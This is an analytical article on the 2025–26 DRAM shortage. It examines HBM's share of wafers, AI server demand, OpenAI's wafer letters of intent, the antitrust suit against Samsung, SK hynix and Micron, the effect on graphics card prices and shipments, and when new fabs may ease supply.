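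HBM accounts for more of the shortage over a longer period. HBM production capacity grew from perhaps 110,000 wafers a month in 2023 to around 440,000 in late 2026. If it had stayed at the 2023 level and the makers had still built the same factories, conventional DRAM would now have about 21% more wafers. HBM's earlier growth left the industry with little spare capacity when server demand jumped.

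### How much of the price rise could HBM explain?

The effect of additional supply on prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at all prices, then

new price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

The table applies this formula to two cases. In the first, conventional DRAM gets all of HBM's wafers. In the second, HBM's share of wafers stays at its late-2025 level of 18%, which gives conventional DRAM 5% more wafers than it has now.

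| Elasticity | Price change with no HBM (28% more supply) | Price change with HBM's share still at 18% (5% more supply) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −81% | −28% |
| 0.3 | −56% | −15% |
| 0.5 | −39% | −10% |
| 1 | −22% | −5% |

TrendForce's figures imply that contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 were 5 to 5.7 times as high as a year earlier, so prices would have to fall by 80% or slightly more to undo the increase. Removing HBM altogether could cause a fall that large only if demand hardly responded to price. Reversing HBM's growth in 2026 would lower prices by much less than 80% at every elasticity in the table.

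Demand for DRAM is probably inelastic in the short run. A PC doesn't work without it, and a cloud company is unlikely to leave an expensive accelerator idle to save on server memory. But the exact elasticity is uncertain and may have changed as prices rose, so the table gives only rough estimates. Still, if the supply of conventional DRAM grew slightly while its price rose fivefold, buyers must have wanted much more of it than the year before.

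### AI servers also use conventional DRAM

An AI server uses roughly eight times as much memory as an ordinary one, according to Bajarin, and much of it isn't HBM. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM4, which takes up as much wafer area as 62 TB of DDR5 at a trade ratio of three. The rack can also carry up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X. If LPDDR5X needs about as much silicon per bit as DDR5, it accounts for 47% of the memory's wafer area in a fully fitted rack.

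In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) gives a similar split for NVIDIA's previous generation. She estimates that a board with two GPUs uses about half a wafer of memory, with 30% of a wafer going to HBM and 20% to LPDDR5X. The LPDDR5X, which is conventional DRAM, therefore accounts for 40% of the board's wafer use.

Data centres also contain many servers without accelerators, which use only conventional DRAM. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will consume 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If that range applies to DRAM bits, data centres will use 57–74% of DRAM wafers, and HBM will account for only 30–39% of those wafers. This calculation is rough because the estimates may include flash memory and not every server in a data centre is used for AI.

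The timing of the price increases also points to server memory as a cause. HBM capacity grew by about 100,000 wafers a month in 2025, at least as much as the middle of the estimates for 2026. Yet prices rose most steeply only after cloud companies began ordering much more server memory in the second half of 2025. Since early 2026, server DDR5 has earned more per wafer than HBM, which would be hard to explain if AI companies were short only of HBM.

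The effect of HBM on the shortage can't be completely separated from the effect of AI companies' demand for conventional DRAM. With less HBM, these companies couldn't have built as many servers, so they would have needed less conventional DRAM too. AI as a whole therefore explains the shortage better than HBM alone.

### The slump of 2022–23

Memory makers entered the AI boom after a severe glut. In *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025), Hutcheson puts memory inventories at 31 weeks of supply in the first quarter of 2023. SK hynix and Micron had announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). Bajarin estimates that memory industry revenue fell to about $85–90 billion in 2023, compared with a forecast of $550–570 billion for 2026.

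The production cuts themselves don't explain a shortage that became severe in late 2025. Hutcheson writes that conditions were back to normal by 2024, and a maker can restart an idle line much faster than it can build a new one. Cuts in investment have a longer effect. According to CSIS, a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, so one that a maker postponed in 2023 could easily still not be producing in 2026. Bajarin names cleanroom space as the main limit on supply and expects most new factories to add little before the second half of 2027.

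The makers had another reason for caution in April 2025, when the United States raised tariffs. Hutcheson considers their expectation of a slowdown in the second half of the year reasonable, and links it to their plans to end DDR4 production. Burch reports that device makers also cut their safety stocks because of the tariffs. Korean makers stored used production machines that smaller memory makers would normally have bought, because they feared US retaliation if the machines reached companies with links to China. The sources don't give figures in wafers for these effects, but the effects help explain why so few people in the industry were prepared for the demand that followed.

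### Are the makers holding back?

IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) names AI demand as the primary cause of the shortage, but adds that memory makers are deliberately limiting their growth. It describes supply as "more controlled than constrained" and says the makers put profitability ahead of volume.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can afford to expand. TechInsights expects them to generate roughly $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the whole of the previous decade. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its operations and investments, so the forecast already subtracts spending on new factories. Another $15–20 billion factory would use 5–7% of the $300 billion.

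But once prices had surged, even makers that wanted to expand could add little production in the short run, because a factory can't be built within months. There is some evidence that the makers are trying to get more DRAM out of the buildings they have. According to Burch, Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would move some flash memory production to DRAM, even though flash prices were also rising. Growth of 6–8% in wafer starts is compatible with both explanations. Restraint was probably most important in 2023 and 2024, when the makers could still have started factories that would be producing now.

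### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Lenovo's finance chief, Winston Cheng, said in late 2025 that its memory inventory was about 50% above normal, and the module maker Apacer has also built up a large inventory. If buyers of half the world's DRAM added four weeks of supply to their inventories over a year, total demand would rise by about 4%, as much as bit shipments grew in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

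Burch reports that DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Bajarin puts the major producers' stocks at three to four weeks in February 2026. The fall shows that buyers were taking more memory than producers made, but some of that memory may have moved to the buyers' own warehouses.

If stocks really fell by 6.5 weeks' worth of supply in about five months, that would mean about 30% of the DRAM delivered in that period came from stock. That share is too high to fit the production figures, since deliveries didn't fall sharply afterwards. Part of the drop is probably due to faster consumption, which makes the same amount of memory last fewer weeks. Even so, the loss of this reserve may have affected prices in late 2025 more than HBM's growth did in the same months.

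Order books are a poor guide to real demand during a shortage. In late October 2026, SK hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said that customers were asking for more than twice as much as the company could supply (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). Some may be asking for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of what they order.

### OpenAI's letters of intent

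The best-known claim about a single buyer is that OpenAI reserved 40% of the world's DRAM. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent, which are preliminary agreements, with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data centres. The companies described the figure of 900,000 wafers a month in different ways:

- OpenAI (2025) presented it as a production target for Samsung and SK hynix.
- Samsung presented it as the level that OpenAI's memory demand could eventually reach.
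- SK Group (2025) wrote of HBM demand of "up to 900,000 DRAM wafers per month", more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity at the time, and added that the parties would still have to agree on specific volumes.

The 40% figure is OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers as a share of world output. TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, reported it in October 2025 as an upper limit on what the demand "may represent". The arithmetic is about right, since 900,000 wafers are 41–45% of a world total of 2 to 2.2 million. But it compares a future target with current production. Burch quotes Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, as saying that OpenAI wanted the wafers in 2029.

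Samsung and SK hynix couldn't have supplied OpenAI with 900,000 wafers a month in 2026 without abandoning most of their other customers. Burch puts their capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 and 620,000 wafers a month, respectively, so OpenAI would have needed 69% of their combined capacity. Jie describes the 900,000 as "a production target, not a binding order."

There is little public evidence of direct purchases since then. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) reports that Samsung is supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house accelerator, but gives no volumes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited both makers again at the end of October 2026, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* notes that neither announced a new memory deal. That March, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Stargate site in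 Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. OpenAI may still use a lot of memory in accelerators and servers it buys or rents from other companies.

Burch treats the target of 900,000 wafers a month as a contract and concludes that OpenAI is buying far more than it needs. She suggests it may want to keep memory from consumers so they can't run AI models on their own devices. A 10-gigawatt data centre project would need about 3 million boards at half a wafer each, or 1.5 million wafers (Burch arrives at 3 million). Either figure is far below the 10.8 million wafers a year at the full target. But if OpenAI never ordered that many, there is no surplus to explain, and her theory has no other support.

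The letters could still have raised prices by frightening other buyers. By the end of that month, TrendForce had roughly doubled its forecast for the quarter's price increase. But cloud companies were already buying more than expected, and DRAM inventories had been falling since the summer. OpenAI did not take 40% of the world's DRAM off the market, though the letters probably added to the rush to buy.

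### The antitrust case

Some buyers blame the shortage on an illegal agreement between DRAM makers. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies cut production, "coordinated a pivot to HBM" and kept reducing the supply of conventional DRAM while prices soared (MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026). According to TrendForce, the plaintiffs want the court to stop the alleged coordination and award triple damages.

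DRAM makers have fixed prices before. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided a penalty by cooperating with the investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* puts the total fines in that case at roughly $730 million. A later lawsuit alleging supply restrictions from 2016 to 2018 was dismissed, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

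Vickers (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged* that the makers call the new complaint "essentially a repackaged version" of the failed one. They also argue that booming AI demand is an obvious, innocent explanation for their behaviour. Competitors may lawfully make similar decisions as long as they don't agree on them, so the plaintiffs have to point to facts that suggest an agreement.

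Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible, so the decision doesn't establish that there was one. Wise accepted the makers' argument that the shift to HBM doesn't by itself show an agreement. According to the complaint, HBM was more profitable when the shift began, so each company had its own reason to move.

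According to LitNews, other allegations persuaded the judge. All three makers signed long-term HBM contracts, but Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM. Samsung and Micron allegedly delayed or stopped new factories, Micron closed Crucial, and none of the three expanded conventional production much despite record prices. Wise gave particular weight to the claim that in January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them.

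Some of these facts may have innocent explanations that the judge could not consider yet. The complaint alleges that all three makers decided between April and June 2025 to phase out DDR4, and Wise wrote that they offered "no rationale" for such a sudden exit. Hutcheson's account provides one, since the new tariffs reached all three companies in April. The questions to customers could have been meant to detect hoarding, but that wouldn't explain why they were so similar.

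The makers have until 7 December 2026 to answer the complaint. If the plaintiffs can show that the makers agreed to limit conventional DRAM, some of their apparent caution after the slump would have been collusion.

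## How has the shortage affected graphics memory and consumer graphics cards?

By July 2026, the price of graphics memory had roughly quadrupled, if trade reports are right. That added about $55–80 to the cost of making an 8 GB graphics card and $110–160 for a 16 GB card. Average card prices rose by about 15% over the winter, were nearly flat in the spring, and then rose by about 35% in the three months to October. Shipments of desktop cards have been much higher than rumours suggested. They were up 7–8% in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier, although they fell in the third quarter.

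### How the shortage reaches GDDR

When memory makers use a wafer for HBM or server memory, they can't use it for graphics memory. By June 2026, supply constraints had spread from HBM to almost all types of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026).

Graphics cards use very little of the world's DRAM. If the average desktop card has 12 GB, the 11.2 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 contained about 134 million GB. DRAM makers earned $192.6 billion that quarter, so at the earlier estimate of about $1.70 per gigabit, they shipped around 14 billion GB. Desktop cards accounted for about 1% of that. Laptops, consoles and workstations also use graphics memory (GDDR), but its volume is still small compared with server memory.

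The makers could therefore end a shortage of graphics memory by moving a small share of their wafers. They have little reason to do so while server DDR5 sells for more. But NVIDIA buys most GDDR7. It is also the largest buyer of HBM, which probably gives it more influence over suppliers than a phone brand or a module assembler.

Consumer cards also compete with professional cards for GDDR7. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that many buyers use for AI, has 96 GB of it. Wccftech (2026) gives the card's price as $13,250, up by more than 50%. Twelve 8 GB RTX 5060 gaming cards, which together have the same amount of memory, cost about $4,100 in US shops in July.

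NVIDIA's AI demand for GDDR7 probably comes mostly from its RTX PRO line, because the Rubin CPX, which also uses GDDR7, is missing from the company's current list of racks. New orders of the B300, a data-centre GPU, take 26 to 40 weeks, and RTX PRO cards take even longer, according to a Taiwanese newspaper cited in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. Memory makers are planning for more such demand. Notebookcheck reports that SK hynix is aiming its next GDDR7, which runs at 48 Gbit/s per wire, at AI inference (running finished AI models) as well as high-end gaming.

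### GDDR prices and the cost of a card

Graphics memory was cheap for most of 2025. Late that year, TechSpot asked card makers about prices and estimated that it cost $2.50 to $3 per gigabyte, with GDDR7 only slightly more expensive than GDDR6. The spot price of GDDR6 had just risen from about $2.50 to $3.30, while popular DDR5 kits had already doubled in price.

Reports from July 2026 give much higher prices. HostZealot's *NVIDIA RTX 50 SUPER GPU Prices at Risk* (2026) puts a 2 GB GDDR7 chip at around $20, or $10 per gigabyte. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Graphics Card Prices Surge in China* relays a claim that GDDR6 and GDDR7 chips had risen by an average of $19 to $20. That increase may be measured from 2025, when a 2 GB chip cost $5 to $6, because a chip that now costs $20 can't have recently risen by $20. The new price would then be about $25 per chip, or $12.50 per gigabyte.

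Neither figure is a published contract price, and HostZealot is a hosting company's blog. But $10 to $12.50 per gigabyte is plausible, because it is a little below the estimated average for all conventional DRAM. It is also less than half the benchmark contract price of DDR5 in September, so GDDR may have become more expensive since July. Graphics memory was about this expensive in early 2022, when demand for graphics cards peaked and the spot price was $13 per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *GDDR6 VRAM Prices Plummet* (2023).

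NVIDIA and AMD sell the graphics processor and its memory as a package to companies such as Asus and Gigabyte, which build the cards. If they want to keep the same gross margin on the whole package, they have to raise its price by more than the memory's extra cost:

price increase = cost increase ÷ (1 − gross margin)

TechSpot assumes a margin of 50% for AMD's Radeon cards and 60% for NVIDIA's GeForce cards. At those margins, each extra dollar of memory cost adds $2 to the price of a Radeon card and $2.50 to the price of a GeForce card. The table applies these margins to the reported memory prices.

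| | 8 GB card | 16 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cost in late 2025 ($2.50–3 per GB) | $20–24 | $40–48 |
| Memory cost in July 2026 ($10–12.50 per GB) | $80–100 | $160–200 |
| Increase in cost | $56–80 | $112–160 |
| Increase in price at a 50% margin | $112–160 | $224–320 |
| Increase in price at a 60% margin | $140–200 | $280–400 |

The increases reported in China in July were smaller than those in the last two rows. Digital Citizen reported that card makers there were told to expect packages to cost about $90 more with 8 GB of memory, $130 more with 12 GB and $175 more with 16 GB. Those amounts are close to the cost of the memory plus China's 13% value-added tax, so NVIDIA and AMD may have passed on the extra cost with little or no margin, at least in that round.

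### Why 8 GB cards and the most expensive cards do best

When memory is scarce, a graphics company has a reason to put it in the products that earn the most per gigabyte. The table shows each card's price per gigabyte of memory, based on the lowest US shop prices that TechSpot (2026) collected in July 2026.

| Card | Memory | Price | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $340 | $43 |
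| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | 8 GB | $360 | $45 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB | $570 | $36 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $600 | $50 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $960 | $60 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $1,250 | $78 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $3,980 | $124 |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti use the same graphics processor. With 16 GB of memory, NVIDIA's partners can build either one 16 GB card that sells for $570 or two 8 GB cards that sell for $720 in total. The advantage of building two is less than this $150 difference, because the second card also needs its own processor, board and cooler. The difference was larger at launch prices, when the 16 GB version cost only $50 more than the 8 GB one.

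NVIDIA earns more per gigabyte from the RTX 5070 Ti than from any cheaper card, yet the December 2025 reports listed it and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti as the first to be cut. The likely reason is that the RTX 5080 uses the same type of processor and amount of memory but sold for $290 more. The most expensive cards also make the best use of the processor wafers that NVIDIA buys from TSMC and could otherwise use for data-centre chips.

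Prices suggest that the 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti did become scarcer. In the US, the price gap between the 8 GB and 16 GB versions grew from $60 in November 2025 to $210 in July 2026, or about $26 for each additional gigabyte. The gap grew from €80 to €190 in Germany and from £60 to £180 in the UK. For the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of AMD's RX 9060 XT, the US gap only grew from $75 to $90. AMD may have used cheaper memory contracts, accepted a lower margin or had more 16 GB cards to sell, but prices alone aren't enough to determine which.

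### Card prices against launch prices

The most useful price survey comes from Hardware Unboxed, a review channel whose articles appear on TechSpot. The channel looks up the lowest available price for each card model in ten countries and compares it with the launch price, adjusted for exchange rates and local tax. Many buyers pay more than these prices, especially for cards with better coolers.

Graphics card prices were at their lowest in November 2025, when most cards sold at or below their launch prices. Over the next three months, they rose by about 15% on average. Windows Report's *RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti Prices Surge* (2026) gives increases of 31.6% for the RTX 5090, 21.5% for the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and 11% for its 8 GB version. AMD's RX 9070 rose by 7%.

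Prices then stayed almost level through the spring. In July, the average card cost 16% more than at launch, or 10% more excluding the RTX 5090. DDR5 prices, by contrast, had more than quadrupled in eight months. NVIDIA's 8 GB cards were close to their launch prices, while its 16 GB cards were about 20% above theirs.

Memory is only part of a card's cost, and several delays kept higher memory prices from affecting shop prices immediately. TweakTown's *AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards will be more expensive in early 2026* (2025) cites a report that supply agreements had fixed the price of graphics memory until the end of 2025. Cards then take months to build and ship. In July, retailers told TechSpot that they were still selling cards bought months earlier, and that new 16 GB GeForce cards already cost them 10–15% more than a few weeks before.

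Those increases began to reach buyers in August. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* reports that the median price on the US site Newegg rose by 36% for the RTX 5070 and 27% for the RTX 5060. According to TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), GeForce prices rose the most that month in the ten-country survey. Connor (2026) reports in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* that the average card was by then 28% above its launch price, and the RTX 5090 was 136% above.

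Average graphics card prices rose 15% in August, 7% in September and 10% in October, or about 35% in total, according to 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026). Excluding the RTX 5090, cards now cost 44% more than at launch. The US prices below combine 3DM's figures with those in TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

| Lowest US price | Launch | November 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
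|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 (8 GB) | $249 | $250 | $290 | $420 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | $999 | $980 | $1,250 | $2,200 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $1,999 | $2,500 | $3,980 | $9,400 |

Memory costs can fully explain the price increase only for the cheapest of the three cards. The RTX 5050's price rose by $170 between November and October, which is within the $140–200 that memory adds to an 8 GB card at a 60% margin. At the same margin, memory adds $280–400 to the RTX 5080, a quarter to a third of its $1,220 increase. Memory accounts for $560–800 of the RTX 5090's $6,900 increase. Even if GDDR7 now cost as much as the DDR5 benchmark, memory would explain only about a quarter of the RTX 5090's increase.

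The rest reflects too few cards for the number of buyers. TechSpot describes the supply of the RTX 5090 as severely constrained, and its 32 GB of memory makes it attractive for running AI models. Once it costs $9,400, gamers who want a fast card turn to the RTX 5080 and push up that price as well. (The RTX 5050's US price is unusually high. Across the ten countries, it was 41% above its launch price, compared with 68% in the US.)

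Leong (2026) reported in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* that further price increases were expected in November, with NVIDIA's cards rising by up to $500 after AMD raised its prices.

### Reported cuts and counted cards

In December 2025, a report from Board Channels, a Chinese forum for distributors, claimed that NVIDIA would cut GeForce production because of the memory shortage. The hardware site Benchlife also reported the claim and named the two 16 GB cards. Windows Central (2025) puts the planned cut at 30–40% compared with the first half of 2025. In January 2026, another report claimed that NVIDIA was reducing supply to its partners by 15–20%.

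Shipments of desktop graphics cards rose despite the shortage. Jon Peddie, whose firm has tracked the graphics market for decades, counted 12.5 million desktop cards, which he calls add-in boards (AIBs), in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* reports that this was the highest quarterly number since the first quarter of 2022, and that shipments in the first half of 2026 totaled 24.3 million, up from 20.8 million a year earlier.

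A cut of 30–40% across the market would have reduced first-half shipments to between 12.5 and 14.6 million. The shipment count includes AMD and Intel cards, but NVIDIA had about 90% of the market, or roughly 22 million cards, which is more than all three companies together shipped in the first half of 2025. If NVIDIA planned such a cut, the cut didn't affect desktop shipments in those six months.

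Graphics card shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, 9.9% less than in the second quarter and 6.6% less than a year before (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). The table's figures for the other quarters are calculated from the published totals and growth rates. The first quarter is shown as a range because Peddie's growth rate implies 11.3 million, while the half-year total in Tom's Hardware implies 11.8 million.

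| Quarter | Add-in boards shipped |
|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | about 11.7 million |
| Q3 2025 | about 12.0 million |
| Q4 2025 | about 12.0 million |
| Q1 2026 | 11.3–11.8 million |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 million |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 million |

The fall is worse than it looks because shipments normally rise in the third quarter. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, reports average third-quarter growth of 13.6% over the past ten years. At that rate, companies would have shipped about 14.1 million cards, 2.9 million more than they did.

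### Why shipments rose and then fell

Peddie attributes this pattern to people buying early to avoid higher prices, which left fewer buyers for the third quarter. Shipments in the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled 23.7 million, the same as in those two quarters of 2025, so early buying could account for the entire pattern without any change in underlying demand.

It is less clear who bought early. Peddie first suggested that consumers had rushed to the shops, but retailers told TechSpot in July that high prices had slowed sales. Both accounts could be right if shops and PC makers did much of the early buying. Peddie later wrote that PC makers had rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* that shops in China were stockpiling cards by late July. A card in a warehouse counts as shipped, so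 the record quarter doesn't prove that a record number of gamers got new cards.

A shift towards cards with less memory could also have kept shipments up. For example, if cards are split evenly between 8 GB and 16 GB models, they average 12 GB. If the share of 16 GB cards falls to a quarter, the average drops to 10 GB and the same amount of memory is enough for 20% more cards. NVIDIA and AMD adjusted their supply by memory capacity, according to Wccftech, and the reported plan was to cut 16 GB models first. However, Peddie saw sales of high-end cards jump in the second quarter. Sales may have shifted from mid-priced cards to both the cheapest and the most expensive ones, but the published totals don't divide cards by memory or price.

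Another possibility is that NVIDIA cut laptop chips more than desktop cards. Many discrete GPUs (graphics processors separate from the main processor) are soldered into laptops, so the add-in board count excludes them. Notebook shipments fell by 14% in the third quarter. If NVIDIA needed fewer chips for gaming laptops, it could have used the memory for desktop cards. Total GeForce output could then have fallen while desktop shipments grew.

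The count also doesn't measure how many cards people wanted but couldn't buy, or how many RTX 5090s went to AI companies rather than gamers. Peddie reports data-centre boards separately, and those rose by 29% in the third quarter.

The ratio of graphics cards to desktop processors shipped, often used as evidence about PC gaming, is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter, 89 graphics cards shipped for every 100 desktop processors. Tom's Hardware concludes that most of the cards went to gamers buying them on their own. In the third quarter, processor shipments rose from 14 million to 17.4 million and the ratio fell to 64 per 100. People don't change how they build PCs that much in three months, so changes in inventories probably explain most of the drop.

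In November 2026, Board Channels reported another cut, of 20–30% for the three months to January 2027. TechPowerUp notes that the post covers only China. This report is more believable than the forum's December 2025 one because shipments are already falling and the prices of NVIDIA's fastest cards have risen far more than memory costs can explain. The forum was also right that card prices would rise in early 2026, though its production figure didn't match later shipments. Peddie's counts for the next two quarters should show whether the new cut is real and extends beyond China.

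### NVIDIA's revenue and its rivals' position

NVIDIA has less and less financial reason to protect its gaming business. It no longer reports gaming revenue separately, but its total revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that everything else, including graphics cards, brought in about $8.2 billion, or 7% of revenue. Data-centre revenue grew by 21% in that quarter, and growth of just over 9% would have added as much revenue as everything else brought in.

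The growth rates in NVIDIA's results imply that the remaining business still grew by around 40%, from about $5.8 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, total add-in board shipments fell by 6.6%. Higher prices and sales of workstation cards could explain the difference, but NVIDIA's figures don't separate them from gaming.

The shortage of GeForce cards has helped AMD a little. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) puts third-quarter shares at roughly 89% for NVIDIA, 9% for AMD and 2% for Intel. AMD's share was 5% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Over the same period, AMD's quarterly shipments rose from about 600,000 cards to 1 million, while NVIDIA's fell from about 11.3 million to 10 million.

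AMD kept its prices down for longer than NVIDIA. In July, AMD's RX 9070 cost 4% more than at launch and its RX 9070 XT 8% more, while NVIDIA's RTX 5070 Ti, which also has 16 GB of memory, cost about 20% more. One difference is that AMD and Intel use GDDR6 memory in all their cards, while NVIDIA uses GDDR7 in almost all of its current ones, according to PC Gamer. GDDR6 is cheaper, but its price was rising too, so it could only delay AMD's increases. In October, prices rose by 12% for both RX 9070 models and by 17% for the 16 GB RX 9060 XT, more than the average increase across the market, excluding the RTX 5090.

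Intel sells too few cards to relieve the shortage. By July, its Arc cards were becoming harder to find in many countries, and the B580 cost 17% more than at launch. Its price rose by about another 10% in October. The B580 has 12 GB of memory and was meant to be cheap, so an increase in memory prices is a larger share of its price than of a $1,000 card's. AMD and Intel have to buy memory from the same suppliers as NVIDIA, but they buy less HBM.

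### The RTX 50 Super and the next generation

NVIDIA usually releases improved versions of its cards, called Super, about a year after the originals. For the RTX 50 series, the main improvement was supposed to be more memory, using GDDR7 chips that hold 3 GB instead of 2 GB. NVIDIA hasn't announced these cards, so their specifications and release dates are rumours. In July 2026, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) reported that the cards were ready but that the 3 GB chips cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB ones.

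The delay makes sense at HostZealot's prices of $60 to $70 per 3 GB chip. The rumoured RTX 5070 Super would have had six, for 18 GB in total, at a cost of $360 to $420, compared with $120 for the six 2 GB chips in the ordinary RTX 5070. To keep a 60% margin, NVIDIA would have to charge $600 to $750 more for the extra 6 GB, when the ordinary RTX 5070 launched at $550. In late 2025, TechSpot expected the same upgrade to add around $50.

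NVIDIA can use the 3 GB chips more profitably in other products, such as the RTX PRO 6000. That card contains 32 of them, which would cost about $2,100 at those prices, or only 16% of what the card sells for. In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* reported that the 5080 version was very likely to be late too.

The next generation may also take longer. According to the Taiwanese report relayed by TechPowerUp, NVIDIA wanted to start mass production of the RTX 60 series by the end of 2027, but that date could slip. In September, TechRadar's *'Nobody cares, nobody can afford it anyway'* covered a rumour that the cards would arrive in 2028. The two dates are close, since cards made at the end of 2027 would mostly reach shops in 2028. AMD's next generation is also rumoured for 2028. Meanwhile, some distributors have been offered cards from NVIDIA's RTX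 30 series, which first came out in 2020.

Peddie expects the market to shrink while buyers wait. In November, he forecast that shipments would fall 25%, from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. In September, he had forecast a decline of 2.5% a year until 2030, which would have left about 39.5 million that year. If the last quarter of 2026 is about as weak as the third, shipments for 2026 will still be slightly higher than for 2025. They would then have to fall by more than 25% over the following two years to match the November forecast.

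## When could memory supply catch up with demand?

DRAM supply could catch up with demand in 2028, when several new factories should be producing in volume. TrendForce expects contract prices to level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028. The memory makers expect the shortage to last longer, through 2028 or until 2030. They have little time left to change their production capacity before 2028, so the date depends mainly on how much memory AI companies buy.

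### Why new supply takes years

To add a production line, a memory maker needs a site with enough power and water, a building, and a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. It then installs the machines and processes test wafers until enough of the dies work. Large customers run their own tests before they buy. Those tests take longest for HBM because one bad stack can spoil a whole accelerator.

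SK hynix built its M15X fab on its existing site in Cheongju, but still took almost two years to get from the start of construction in April 2024 to the first wafers in early 2026. The fab's initial output is only 0.5% of the industry's 2 million wafers a month.

In March 2026, TrendForce said a lack of clean-room space was severely limiting DRAM production. According to a TrendForce report listed by GII Research, new clean rooms need several years to reach large-scale production. TrendForce expected makers to upgrade their processes and open some clean rooms slightly early in the meantime. An upgrade lets a production line make more bits without a new building, but the line produces less while engineers replace its machines.

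### The main projects

| Project | Latest date | Known output | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | in production since early 2026 | about 10,000 wafers a month at first | HBM4 at first |
| SK hynix Y1, Yongin | first clean room by February 2027 | about 20,000 wafers a month at first | advanced DRAM |
| Micron, Idaho | first DRAM in mid-2027 | not known | DRAM |
| Micron, Hiroshima | first shipments by 2028 | not known | AI memory |
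| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | around 2028 | not known | memory |
| Micron, New York | around 2030 | not known | DRAM |

SK hynix has the most detailed plans. *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) describes a factory in Yongin with three stacked production floors. The company was ordering machines for it in July 2026, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). The factory's first 20,000 wafers a month will increase world output by about 1%.

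In August, SK hynix's board approved two more factories, Y2 in Yongin and M17 in Cheongju, for about 54 trillion won, or $35 billion (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). If they take as long as M15X, neither will process wafers before mid-2028. The company has also brought forward its schedule for the whole Yongin site by 12 years, but it still doesn't expect to meet demand for AI memory (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

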